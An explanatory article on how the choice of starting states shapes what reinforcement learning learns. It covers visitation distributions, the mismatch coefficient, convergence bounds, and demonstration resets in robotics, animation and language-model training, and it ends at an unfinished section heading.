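# How Starting States Shape What Reinforcement Learning Learns

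## What is a starting state, and who decides where training begins?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers have used it to train programs that play Go, legged robots, racing drones and, more recently, the language models behind chatbots. Training consists of many separate attempts, and the situation in which each attempt begins is called its starting state. It might be a board position, a pose of the robot's limbs, or a question that a user might type. A benchmark's designer, a laboratory technician or a piece of software chooses the starting state, and the choice affects what the system can do when training ends.

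### A robot crosses a room

Suppose a robot has to cross a room from the door to its charging dock. The floor has five squares. The direct route goes from the door to the rug, then to the lamp, then to the dock. The fifth square, a corner behind the sofa, is off this route and connects only to the lamp square.

A *state* is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next. In this toy room it is the square the robot stands on; for a real robot it would also include joint angles, speeds and the positions of nearby objects. An *action* is what the robot does in a state, here a move to a neighbouring square. Each action brings a numerical *reward*, 1 if the robot reaches the dock and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end.

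The *discount factor* γ, a number a little below 1, shrinks a reward for every step of delay. The *value* of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the robot collects, on average, by starting there and following the policy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses a navigation task of this kind as its first example. A policy that needs d steps to reach the goal gives the starting square a value of γᵈ. With γ = 0.9, the door has a value of 0.9³ = 0.729 under the direct route, and the corner, two steps from the dock, has a value of 0.9² = 0.81.

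### Where the policy is judged and where it trains

Two separate decisions determine where episodes begin. The *task start distribution*, D, gives the probability of each starting state in the task used to evaluate the policy. The *reset distribution*, μ, gives the probability of each starting state during training. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) uses these letters, but Agarwal and colleagues write μ for the task's own start distribution, so the same formula can mean different things in different papers.

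The two distributions often coincide, but they don't have to. In *Contrastive Initial State Buffer for Reinforcement Learning*, Messikommer, Song and Scaramuzza (2023) first placed a simulated four-legged robot in the middle of a varied landscape and left it to find the stairs and rough ground. They then evaluated it starting from the centre of every type of terrain.

The start matters because it shapes where the policy spends its time. The *visitation distribution* records this as a share for each state s, and Kakade and Langford define it as

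d(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s)

where Pr(sₜ = s) is the probability that the robot stands in s after t steps, and the sum runs over all t from 0 upwards. Early steps count for more than late ones, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. Now let the robot follow one fixed policy: take the direct route, leave the corner by way of the lamp, and stay at the dock after arrival. Under D every episode begins at the door. Under μ half the episodes begin at the door and half in the corner.

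| Square | Share of time, starting from D | Share of time, starting from μ |
|---|---|---|
| Door | 10% | 5% |
| Rug | 9% | 4.5% |
| Lamp | 8.1% | 8.55% |
| Dock | 72.9% | 76.95% |
| Corner | 0% | 5% |

The policy is the same in both columns, and the biggest difference is in the last row. From D the robot never enters the corner, so nothing it does there can affect its score. A second policy could copy the first everywhere except in the corner, where it pushes against the wall for ever. Both policies would score 0.729 from D, but from μ the first scores about 0.77 and the second about 0.36. Mehra, Capone and Schneider (2025) note in *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* that proficiency from one start distribution does not imply proficiency from another. They add that a trainer who cares only about the score from D can still train from somewhere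 else.

### Which starts a trainer can reach

How freely one can choose a starting state depends on the training setup. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of access to an environment.

With *online access*, the trainer can only draw a starting state from D and run forward from there. In the room, someone carries the robot back to the door after every attempt. *Local access* also lets the trainer return to any state the learner has already visited, so the robot could restart at the lamp or in the corner once it had been there. *Random access* lets the trainer query any state, including the corner, even if the robot has never been there.

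Simulators make local access easy because a program can save the simulator's full state at any moment and reload it later. Random access is harder, even in software, because the trainer may not know which states are possible. For a robotic arm, an example from Yin and colleagues, someone would have to know which combinations of position and velocity the laws of physics allow. Local access avoids this problem because it returns only to states the learner has already visited. Yin and colleagues note that most reinforcement learning algorithms nevertheless use online access and don't take advantage of this ability of simulators.

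*The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) describes another arrangement, which Kakade and Langford had also assumed. The trainer can draw starting states from a given reset distribution but cannot choose a particular state. The distribution may include states that the learner would never have found alone. Its usefulness depends on its *coverage*, meaning whether it gives enough probability to the states that a good policy visits. Theorists measure coverage with a ratio called the mismatch coefficient.

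Physical robots allow much less control over where training begins. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Leave no Trace* that setting up a new starting state on a real robot often requires a person to put the scene back in order, which interrupts data collection. Some states also can't be reversed, as when a robot learning to clean glasses breaks them.

In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured in simulation what happens when those resets become rare. They took two pre-trained models that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, and trained them further on tasks such as putting an object on a plate. Each task lasted 80 steps. Between resets, each task began with the scene as the previous one had left it, so the policy was in effect producing its own μ. Evaluation always used freshly arranged scenes. One of the models, OpenVLA, reached 65%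 success when trained with a reset before every task, 37% with a reset every four tasks, and 0% with a reset every 32.

Follow-up tests help separate two problems in that experiment. One is that the starting states were unfamiliar, since the models' original training data mostly began from a fixed arm pose. Returning the arm to that pose between tasks, which needs no human help, raised the success rate of the second model, SpatialVLA, by 25 percentage points at the four-task interval and by 10 at the 32-task interval. The other problem is that objects drifted out of the arm's reach, after which no policy could have earned a reward. When Wu and colleagues added a reset whenever this happened, SpatialVLA's success rate at the longest interval rose from 14% to 64%. Untidy starts also had a benefit, because policies that trained with a reset every four tasks coped better with new object layouts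 than policies that always began from a tidy scene.

AI agents can decide where training begins. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents wrote the reset routines for real robot arms, and people assessed the routines during set-up. For delicate tasks, these routines put the robot directly at the start of the hardest phase, such as the moment before a pin enters its hole, so that practice concentrates on the step where attempts usually fail.

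### From rooms to text

The same terms apply to language models, where the state is the text so far. *Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on estimating the value of partly written answers, describes the usual setup, in which the prompt is the initial state, each token (a word or a piece of one) is an action, the discount factor is 1, and the reward comes only when the answer is complete. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, so the only randomness is in which token the model generates next.

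*CPGD* (2025), a paper on making reinforcement learning for language models more stable, explains that the distribution of starting states comes from the collection of training prompts, so whoever assembles the prompts decides where training begins. Some researchers use a coarser description, also covered in *CPGD*, that treats the whole answer as a single action. An episode then lasts one step and has no intermediate state to start from.

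When each token counts as a step, training can start partway through an answer. The trainer supplies the first part of the answer, called a *prefix*, and the model continues from there, so the starting state is the prompt plus the prefix. Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, observe that resetting a language model only requires feeding it a partial sentence along with the prompt. This takes almost no effort, whereas resetting a robot in a laboratory takes labour. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, use such resets to start the model partway through correct solutions to hard reasoning problems.

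Restoring an earlier state is harder when a language model acts on a computer. A coding agent edits files, installs packages and runs programs, so its state includes the condition of the machine as well as the conversation. If a trainer restores only the conversation, the agent may read that it installed a package that is no longer there. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves the whole file system after every turn and pairs each copy with the matching conversation. It also forbids background processes, so that everything needed for the next turn is on the disk. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead rebuilds the state by rerunning the agent's saved steps, which avoids storing the copies but repeats the work. Both methods give a coding agent the local access that simulators offer.

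### Learning from an expert

Trial and error is often slow, so many projects begin with *demonstrations*, recordings of an expert doing the task. If a person steers the robot from the door to the dock ten times, the recordings contain the door, the rug, the lamp and the dock. The distribution of states the expert visits, ρ_E, then matches the D column of the table above and does not include the corner.

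*Imitation learning* trains a policy to copy an expert. In its simplest form, it is supervised learning with the state as the input and the expert's action as the correct output. Mehra and colleagues describe such methods as highly brittle and in need of large amounts of good data. *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) reports one form of this brittleness in a home-built robot arm that had learned from 43 demonstrations to place a cube in a tray. The policy succeeded on its first try when tested on its own, but it failed all five attempts in a continuous loop, where each attempt began wherever the arm had last stopped. Every demonstration had begun from the arm's home pose, and returning the arm to that pose between attempts fixed the problem. Five attempts on one machine are too few to establish a failure rate, but the fix strongly suggests that the starting pose caused the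 failures.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* uses the same recordings to infer a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour. An observer of the ten crossings might conclude that reaching the dock earns the reward. The trainer then usually trains a policy on the inferred reward by trial and error, and must again choose where episodes begin. One option is the *expert reset*, which starts an episode in a state from a demonstration. If the trainer draws those states in proportion to how often the expert visited them, μ becomes ρ_E.

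### Why the choice is puzzling

In theory, the start should be only a technical setting. Agarwal and colleagues prove that in problems of this kind there is a policy that is optimal from every starting state. The best way to leave the corner does not depend on how often the robot starts there, and changing μ does not change the optimal policy.

However, a learner has a limited number of episodes and observes rewards only from the states those episodes pass through. Messikommer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to race through a course of gates, using the same learning algorithm and reward with two different sets of starting states. When every episode began at the original start, the success rate was 0.2. When 80% of episodes began in states selected from the drone's own earlier flights, it was 0.9. Although the starting states had no bearing on which policy was best, they determined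 which situations the drone learned from, and therefore which policy it found.

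## Why does the starting distribution change what is learned?

The best policy for a task is the same wherever episodes begin, because a policy can take the best action in each state separately. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) credits this theorem to Bellman and Dreyfus (1959). *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (Xiao, 2022) describes the solution as insensitive to the choice of start distribution. One could therefore argue that the choice of reset distribution μ is a matter of convenience.

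The objection holds only if training continues until it finds the best policy and the policy can choose its action in each state independently of its choices in other states. Real training stops after a limited number of episodes and searches a limited *policy class*, the set of policies the learner can represent, which may not include the best policy. More training can sometimes make up for badly chosen starts when time is the only constraint, but if the policy class is too limited, more training from the same starts only brings the learner closer to the wrong policy.

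### Training follows the policy's own visits

*Policy gradient methods* are a large family of algorithms that adjust a policy in small steps. At each step the algorithm works out how the score would respond to a small change in each of the policy's parameters, and then moves the parameters in the direction that raises the score. That direction, the gradient, is proportional to

Σₛ d(s) · Σₐ ∇π(a|s) · Q(s, a)

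Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and ∇π(a|s) describes how that probability changes with the parameters. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the average discounted reward the robot collects if it takes action a in s and follows the policy from then on. The starting states enter directly only through d(s), the visitation distribution. Other things being equal, a square where the robot spends 10% of its time has ten times the influence of one where it spends 1%, and a square it never enters has no influence.

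Kakade and Langford used a chain of states to show how harmful this weighting can be. The learner starts at the left end, and the goal is at the right end. In each state, two of the three actions lead left and one leads right. A learner that picks actions at random drifts away from the goal, and in a chain of n states it needs 3(2ⁿ − n − 1) steps on average to get there. That is about 3,000 steps for 10 states, 3 million for 20, and on the order of 10¹⁵ for 50. Until it reaches the goal, the learner receives no reward, so any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero and the policy doesn't change. Kakade and Langford point out that zero is quite an accurate estimate of the gradient's size, because the true gradient is tiny, but it doesn't give the gradient's direction, which the learner needs to improve.

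Changing the starting distribution solves the problem without changing the algorithm. If μ spreads the starts evenly over the 50 states, one episode in 50 begins next to the goal, and a third of those reach it on the first step. At least one episode in 150 therefore earns a reward, even though the policy still acts at random.

Distance cannot explain the slow learning in Kakade and Langford's other example, which has only two states, i and j. The learner initially spends about 80% of its time in i and 20% in j. One action in i leads straight back to i, and following the gradient makes that action more likely. As the learner repeats it more often, it spends less time in j, so j gets less weight in the gradient and learning there slows down, even though the policy must improve in j to earn more. Sampling noise cannot explain the slowdown either, because Kakade and Langford followed the gradient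 with an infinitesimally small learning rate. The share of time in j fell from 0.2 to as low as 10⁻⁷, and the average reward stayed close to 1 for a very long time during training. At that lowest share, a learner that had to estimate the gradient from its own experience would visit j about once in ten million steps.

### How far a policy falls short

In both examples, the current policy rarely visits states that a better policy would visit often. Kakade and Langford stated this precisely in a result now called the *performance difference lemma*. It uses the *advantage* A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better it is to take action a once in state s and then return to the current policy than to follow the current policy throughout. Kakade and Langford multiply all values by 1 − γ, so that values lie between 0 and 1 when rewards do. If the robot receives a reward of 1 for every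 step it spends at the dock, the value of the door is still 0.729 on this scale.

Write d(s; π, μ) for the share of time that policy π spends in s when its episodes start from μ. For any two policies π and π′, and for starts from D, the lemma is

score of π′ − score of π = 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d(s; π′, D) · Σₐ π′(a|s) · A(s, a)

where A is the advantage under π.

The proof adds up advantages along an episode. Suppose the robot follows π′, and let V be the value of a state under π. At each step, the reward for the action π′ chooses, plus the discounted V of the next state, minus the V of the current state, is on average the advantage of that action. Summing these differences over the episode, with the usual discounting, cancels every intermediate V, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves the discounted reward that π′ collects minus the value of π at the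 start, which is on average the gap in score. The discounted sum of the state probabilities over all steps equals the visitation distribution divided by 1 − γ, which explains the fraction in front.

We can check the lemma with the room example. Half the episodes begin at the door and half in the corner, and the two policies differ only in the corner, where one leaves and the other pushes against the wall. Leaving has an advantage of 0.81, and the better policy spends 5% of its time in the corner. The lemma gives a difference of 10 × 0.05 × 0.81 = 0.405, which matches the gap between the earlier scores of about 0.77 and 0.36.

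A worse policy shows why the choice of visitation distribution matters. Suppose the robot turns back toward the door from every square except the dock. Starting from D, it never leaves the door and scores 0. Stepping from the door to the rug, or from the rug to the lamp, has no advantage because the robot would then turn back. Only the step from the lamp to the dock has a positive advantage, 0.9. The best policy spends 8.1% of its time at the lamp, so the lemma gives a gap of 10 × 0.081 × 0.9 = 0.729, the full value of the door. However, the gradient weights the lamp by the time the *current* policy spends there, which is zero, so training from D leaves the policy unchanged.

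When starts are spread evenly over the five squares, the same bad policy spends 3.8% of its time at the lamp, partly because some episodes begin there and partly because the robot passes through on its way out of the corner. This gives the advantage of 0.9 enough weight for the policy to improve.

### The mismatch coefficient

Kakade and Langford used the lemma to derive a guarantee for training under any reset distribution μ. Suppose training from μ has reached a policy π that has little room for improvement in the states it visits. Precisely, the advantage of the best action in each state, averaged over d(s; π, μ), is less than ε. Let π⋆ be an optimal policy. Three steps then bound the performance gap between π⋆ and π in the real task, which starts from D.

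1. By the lemma, the gap is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the average of the best advantages, weighted by d(s; π⋆, D), the visits of the optimal policy.
2. The learner controls only the average weighted by its own visits, d(s; π, μ). Switching from one set of weights to the other costs at most a factor equal to the largest ratio d(s; π⋆, D) / d(s; π, μ) over all states.
3. A policy spends at least a share (1 − γ)μ(s) of its time in s, because the first step of each episode alone contributes that much. Replacing d(s; π, μ) by this smaller number gives a bound that no longer depends on π.

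The result is

gap ≤ ε/(1 − γ)² · maxₛ [ d(s; π⋆, D) / μ(s) ]

The *mismatch coefficient* in this formula is the largest ratio, across all states, of how often a good policy visits a state to how often training starts there. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, a coefficient of 1 limits the gap to 0.1. A coefficient of 10 or more guarantees nothing, because the limit is then at least 1 and no gap on this scale can exceed 1.

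| Reset distribution in the room | Mismatch coefficient | Guaranteed limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Always the door (μ = D) | Infinite | None |
| Half door, half corner | Infinite | None |
| Even over all five squares | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| In proportion to the best policy's visits | 1 | 0.1 |

The coefficient is infinite in the first two rows because the best policy visits the rug and μ never starts there. Xiao notes that starting evenly across all states keeps the coefficient at or below the number of states. That limit is low for a room with five squares, but a robot arm or a board game has so many states that the limit is useless, and the trainer needs some idea of where to start.

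Kakade and Langford proposed an algorithm, *conservative policy iteration*, that is certain to reach such a stopping point. In each round it looks for a policy with a large average advantage and moves only part of the way toward it, by taking the new policy's action with a small probability and the old policy's action otherwise. With rewards between 0 and 1, it stops after at most 72/ε² rounds, with less than 2ε of average advantage left to gain. This limit does not depend on μ, but the quality of the final policy does. A trainer who chose poor starts therefore could not tell from the training time. The run would still stop within the same limit, with a policy that has little left to gain in the states used for training but may do badly in the task.

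They advise using prior knowledge of the states that an optimal policy tends to visit, which can come from an expert's recordings or the learner's own earlier episodes. They also suggest drawing each start from D with some probability β and from μ otherwise. This mixture makes it possible to improve on the real task during training, and it raises the mismatch coefficient by at most a factor of 1/(1 − β), or 2 for an equal mixture.

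Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved that a learner with only a set of candidate policies sometimes has to be given a good reset distribution. They constructed problems in which a reset distribution with a coverage coefficient of only 2 exists, but without it such a learner needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even if it can try any action in any state it specifies. Their result does not cover learners that also start with a suitable set of candidate value functions, which an earlier theorem shows can succeed with local access alone.

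### How long training takes

The bound describes where training ends up once it can barely improve further. Agarwal and colleagues studied how long training takes to get there in the simplest case, where the policy is a table with a separate probability for each action in each state. They proved that plain gradient ascent on that table needs a number of updates at most proportional to the square of the mismatch coefficient. Starting states that make the coefficient ten times larger can therefore raise this upper limit a hundredfold. Xiao later improved the formula so that halving the permitted error doubles the limit instead of quadrupling it, but the limit still grows with the square of the coefficient.

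Such a guarantee could be too pessimistic, so Agarwal and colleagues also looked for a case in which poor starts do stall training. They used a chain with H + 2 states and four actions, where every episode begins at one end and only the far end gives a reward. If the policy gives the correct action a probability below one quarter in every state, the gradient is smaller than (1/3)^(H/4). For H = 1,000, that is below 10⁻¹¹⁹, while the policy's value is still roughly an eighth or more below the maximum. The calculation uses exact gradients, so collecting more data would not help. The result applies only to gradient methods, and algorithms that deliberately seek out unfamiliar states solve the same chain in a reasonable number of episodes.

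Wide coverage does not ensure fast learning either. Most practical policies use a *softmax*, a formula that turns unrestricted numbers into probabilities. For softmax policies stored as tables, Agarwal and colleagues proved that gradient ascent eventually reaches the best policy if μ gives every state some probability, and left open what happens otherwise. They could not bound how long this takes. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) showed in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* that convergence can take extremely long. They started training evenly from all states, so the mismatch coefficient was at most the number of states. They also gave every action the same initial probability and computed exact gradients. With this setup, the number of updates needed on a problem they constructed, with at most three actions per state, grows faster than exponentially with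 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter.

The delay in their problem builds up along a chain of key states. Each state can be learned only after the state two places earlier, and takes roughly that state's learning time raised to the power 1.5. If the first states took 1,000 updates, later ones would take about 32,000, then 5.6 million, then 13 billion. A good reset distribution makes sure that the learner practises in every state, but it can't make the action values in one state informative before the policy has improved in another.

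The *natural policy gradient*, a different update rule, avoids much of this trouble by rescaling each step according to how strongly the parameters affect the policy's behaviour. For softmax tables, Agarwal and colleagues showed that the rescaling cancels the factor d(s), so learning is as fast in rarely visited states as in common ones. The number of updates needed is then at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε), regardless of the mismatch coefficient or the number of states. With γ = 0.9 and a permitted error of 0.1, on a scale where values run up to 10, the limit is 2,000 updates. Li and colleagues see this contrast as a reason for the practical success of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm related to the natural gradient.

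The figure of 2,000 updates is for a learner that knows the exact advantage of every action in every state it could reach. A real learner estimates advantages from its episodes, and it has little data on states where it spends little time. The natural gradient removes the effect of the starting states on step size, but they still affect which data the learner collects. In the version of the theorem that allows for estimation and limited policies, Agarwal and colleagues' limit on the error again contains terms that grow as coverage gets worse.

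### The discounting that practical code leaves out

In the theory, a visit at step t counts with weight γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a state the robot reaches at step 50 has about 1/200 the weight of its starting state. Common implementations of PPO and similar algorithms omit this weighting. They store the steps from recent episodes in a buffer and draw training examples from it at random, so step 50 counts as much as step 0. Starting states therefore have less weight in training than the formulas above suggest.

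Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied this shortcut in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*. For policies stored as tables, training still converges to the best policy, provided every state has some chance of being a starting state. The shortcut can speed up or slow down the last stage of training. It is faster if, under the optimal policy, the ratio of each state's discounted share of visits to its undiscounted share averages below 1 across the states. For other kinds of policy, they proved that the difference between the two visitation distributions shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ, so the shortcut matters little when γ is close to 1.

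Their experiments with small neural networks are consistent with this. On two grid worlds and a swinging-arm task, training with the shortcut became more like training with the correct weights as γ approached 1. At lower γ, learning was often faster with the shortcut, though on one grid world the correct weights gave faster improvement at first in some settings. Wang and colleagues also cite Nota and Thomas, who found cases where the shortcut leads to a worse policy.

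The shortcut changes the third step of the bound. With discounting, a starting state s gets at least (1 − γ)μ(s) of the weight. Without discounting, that minimum becomes μ(s) divided by the average episode length, so carefully chosen starts have less effect when episodes are long. If episodes last 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, the guaranteed weight of a starting state drops from 1% of μ(s) to 0.1%.

### When the policy cannot tell two states apart

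So far the policy could have learned the right action in every state, given enough time. Now consider a one-step task with two possible starting states, A and B, which give the policy the same input. Acting earns a reward of 1 in A and −10 in B, and waiting earns 0 in both. A robot might face this choice when it has to pick up a cup and its camera can't show whether the cup is cracked. Because the policy can't distinguish the two states, it must act with the same probability in both, even though acting is better in A and waiting is better in B.

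Let b be the share of episodes that begin in B. Acting then earns (1 − b) − 10b = 1 − 11b on average, which is positive when b is below 1/11 (about 9%) and negative when b is above it. The best available policy is therefore to always act when b is below 1/11 and to always wait when b is above it. Acting some of the time earns an average reward between those of the two policies, so it is never better than both.

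Suppose B makes up 5% of the starts in the real task. Acting would then earn an average of 0.45 per episode. A cautious trainer who wants the learner to get plenty of practice with the dangerous state starts half the training episodes in B. Acting averages −4.5 in training, so the learner learns to wait, which earns 0 in the task. The opposite error reduces reward more. If B makes up 20% of the real starts and the trainer leaves it out of training, the learner always acts and loses an average of 1.2 per episode in the task.

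Longer training changes neither outcome, because in each case the learner has found the best policy it can represent for the starts it received. Mixing in some starts from D may not help either. An equal mixture of the cautious trainer's starts and the real ones contains 27.5% B, and waiting is still the better policy on that mixture. Kakade and Langford had warned that, within a restricted class, the policy that does best from μ may do poorly from D.

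The mismatch coefficient gives no sign of the problem. For the cautious trainer it is only 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. Agarwal, Bullins and Singh (2022), in *Variance-Reduced Conservative Policy Iteration*, use a bound with an extra term that accounts for the policy class. In the notation used here, it is

gap ≤ 1/(1 − γ)² · mismatch coefficient · (ε + e)

where ε is now the average advantage still available within the class. The term e measures how far the class falls short of choosing the best action everywhere, on average over the states visited in training. In the example, choosing the best action in each state would earn 0.5 from the cautious trainer's starts, and the best policy in the class earns 0, so e = 0.5. With a single step, γ is 0 and the fraction in front is 1. Once ε has reached zero, the bound is 1.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. That is exactly how far waiting falls short of the ideal policy in the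 real task. Better training can reduce ε, but e stays until someone changes the policy class or the starts.

In longer tasks, a limited policy class can also make learning slow, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues showed with a problem that resembles a combination lock. The learner chooses between two actions at each of H steps, and only one sequence, unknown to the learner, earns the reward. Each underlying situation appears in so many forms that the learner almost never sees the same form twice. The reset distribution covers everything the task could require, with a coverage coefficient of 6. It also includes a decoy track that no episode starting from D can reach, where the reward at the end is reversed.

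In each later step, a quarter of the resets land on the correct track, a quarter on the decoy, and half on a losing track that gives the reward at random half the time. The secret sequence succeeds on the correct track and fails on the decoy, so from these resets it earns the reward exactly half the time, as does every other sequence. Practice from the resets therefore gives the learner no useful information, and it has to search from D, which takes a number of episodes exponential in H. Coverage that is too broad can do harm. The mismatch coefficient doesn't capture this harm because it only penalizes states that μ leaves out.

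Learning can fail even when the policy class contains the best policy, which it does not in the lock problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues give a two-step example in which this happens to a standard algorithm, *policy search by dynamic programming*, which learns the last step first and then works backwards. The training starts include a state the task never reaches, and averaged over these starts, the two actions at the last step look almost equally good. The algorithm may then pick the wrong one by chance, in which case it goes on to choose a wrong first action that fits it.

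Local access can make problems like the lock solvable. If the learner can return to the same state and try an action there repeatedly, it can eventually tell from the rewards which track it is on. Krishnamurthy and colleagues designed an algorithm that combines such returns with a broad reset distribution and works backwards from the last step. They proved that it finds nearly the best policy in the class with a manageable number of samples, provided that the problem has a small number of underlying situations and the reset distribution meets a stricter coverage condition. Saving and reloading a simulator is therefore useful even to a trainer who already has good starting states.

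### What the bounds leave out

These results are worst-case limits and can be very far from what happens in practice. The five-square room, with three actions per square, starts spread evenly and γ = 0.9, is an example. Agarwal and colleagues' formula for plain gradient ascent requires more than a trillion updates to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 on a scale that runs up to 10. Yet the room has only 243 policies that pick a fixed action in each square, few enough to try one by one. A large bound gives no assurance that training will succeed, but it does not imply that training will fail.

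The mismatch coefficient is also a maximum over all states, including those where there is nothing to learn. If the robot starts equally often at the door, the rug and the lamp, its starting states cover every decision on the route. The coefficient is still infinite, because the best policy spends most of its time at the dock, where no episode begins. The bound in the second step of the derivation uses the time the learner spends in each state, so it avoids this problem once the robot sometimes reaches the dock. That bound is harder to use before training because it depends on the policy that training produces.

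The largest omission is generalization. The coefficient treats every state separately, but neural networks share parameters across states, so practice in one place usually changes behaviour in similar places. Agarwal and colleagues took a step toward including this. They considered policies that score each action by a weighted sum of k features, such as distances and angles, and replaced part of the mismatch coefficient with a number that measures how well the starts cover the features. They proved that some set of starts always keeps this number at or below k, however many states there are, and that a trainer can find such a set from the features alone, without knowing the best policy. Each start in the set specifies a first action as well as a state, and at most k² of these combinations are needed, or 144 for a robot with 12 features.

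That guarantee covers only the error from limited data. If no weighted sum of the features can match the true action values, a further error remains. Its size depends on how well the fit from the training states carries over to the states a good policy visits. Sharing parameters can make that error worse. In the one-step example, each episode that begins in B lowers the probability of acting in A as well, because the policy has only one probability to adjust.

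## What is gained by starting episodes inside a demonstration?

In theory, starting states should cover the states a good policy visits, but a trainer rarely knows those states before training. A single successful demonstration by an expert supplies some of them, and a simulator can often start an episode from any moment in the recording. In all the tasks below, the trainer specified the reward in advance. Starting episodes inside a demonstration raises further difficulties when the trainer must also infer the reward from the expert.

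### How a demonstration reset works

1. Record an expert doing the task and keep the sequence of states.
2. At the start of a training episode, pick a moment from the recording at random.
3. Set the simulator to the state at that moment, including speeds as well as positions.
4. Let the policy act from there, collect the reward and update the policy as usual.

The recording doesn't need to contain the expert's actions. A motion-capture clip of a jump gives the position of each limb over time but not the forces that moved it, so the policy still has to learn those forces by trial and error. Evaluation still begins from the task's own start distribution D.

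In the five-square room, drawing starts evenly from the four squares of a recorded crossing gives a mismatch coefficient of 2.9, compared with 3.6 for drawing them evenly from all five squares. The gain is small because the expert skipped only one square. The state of a simulated human body takes about 200 numbers to describe, and drawing starts evenly from all possible states would mostly produce contorted or falling bodies. A recording would still give a short list of useful poses.

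### Learning to land before learning to jump

The best-known early use of the method is in computer animation. In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) trained simulated characters to reproduce recorded human movements, from walking to backflips. At each step, the reward measured how closely the character's joint angles, joint speeds, hand and foot positions and centre of mass matched the recording at that moment. The researchers called starting episodes from states in the demonstration *reference state initialization*, and noted that others had used similar strategies for two-legged walking and robotic manipulation.

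DeepMimic uses a backflip to explain the benefit. From a fixed start, the learner has to master the motion in order, beginning with the jump. But a jump that ends in a crash gets less reward than staying on the ground, so until the character can land, training discourages it from jumping. In terms of the performance difference lemma, jumping has a negative advantage under the current policy. A successful flip is also so sensitive to the take-off that random variation hardly ever produces one, so the learner is unlikely to discover that turning over in the air brings a high reward. If some episodes begin in mid-air, the character practises landing from the start of training. Once it can land reliably, jumping gets more reward than staying on the ground.

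To test this, Peng and colleagues trained policies with and without the resets and evaluated them all from a fixed start. Removing the resets lowered the score (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.791 to 0.730 for the backflip and from 0.823 to 0.717 for a sideways flip. It raised the score by 0.01 or less for a spinning kick and for walking.

These small differences in score understate how much the starting states mattered. Without the resets, the character never learned to turn over in the air for the backflip, and instead made a small backwards hop while staying upright. Its score probably stayed high because the reward adds up similarity over the whole clip, and a character that crouches and hops at the right moments matches much of it.

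Most of these figures come from a single training run, although Peng and colleagues observed consistent behaviour when they repeated runs. They also tested ending an episode as soon as the character's torso or head touched the ground. Without that rule, the backflip scored only 0.379, because the character could fall over and mime the motion on the floor. Like the choice of starting state, this rule affects which states make up the training data.

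### Stacking blocks, with and without resets

A year earlier, Nair, McGrew and colleagues tried demonstration resets on a simulated robot arm that stacks blocks, in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017). People recorded 100 demonstrations through a virtual-reality interface. In the version with resets, some training episodes began at a random moment of a random demonstration, with that demonstration's final arrangement of blocks as the goal.

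The version without resets also kept the demonstrations among its training examples, and it pulled the policy toward the demonstrated action wherever the learner's value estimate was higher for that action than for the policy's choice. The comparison therefore measures what resets add to a system that already learns from demonstrations.

| Tower | When the reward changes | Success without resets | Success with resets |
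|---|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks | Only when the tower is complete | 99% | 97% |
| 3 blocks | Only when the tower is complete | 99% | 89% |
| 4 blocks | Only when the tower is complete | 1% | 54% |
| 4 blocks | With each block in place | 91% | 73% |
| 5 blocks | With each block in place | 49% | 50% |
| 6 blocks | With each block in place | 4% | 32% |

Resets helped most where the learner otherwise almost never finished the tower, and made it worse at several tasks it could already do. The clearest comparison is between the two rows for four blocks, where the tower is the same. Resets raised the success rate from 1% to 54% when only a complete tower earned a reward, but lowered it from 91% to 73% when each block earned one.

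Nair and colleagues explain that starting episodes inside a demonstration helps because building higher is risky. A learner that has placed a few blocks may knock them over if it continues, so it learns to stop early. Episodes that begin with a nearly finished tower regularly bring higher rewards, which makes continuing worthwhile. But Nair and colleagues also point out that resets do harm by shifting training toward late states and inflating the value estimates. Training on the last blocks leaves less time for the first ones, which the learner has to place in every evaluation.

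Each method was run only five times with three blocks, twice with four and five blocks, and once with six, so the rise from 4% to 32% rests on a single run of each method. Nair and colleagues also write that resets greatly helped with five blocks, but the final success rates of 49% and 50% do not support this.

Sometimes an engineer can choose a useful start without any demonstration. Nair and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a robot had to lift a block to a point in the air. When half the episodes started with the block already in the gripper, this became the easiest of three tasks. Without those starts, the same algorithm never solved it, because random movements almost never produce a grasp. But the engineer had to know that grasping was the obstacle, and a task with several objects may have no single moment from which the rest is easy.

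### Starts from an optimal policy

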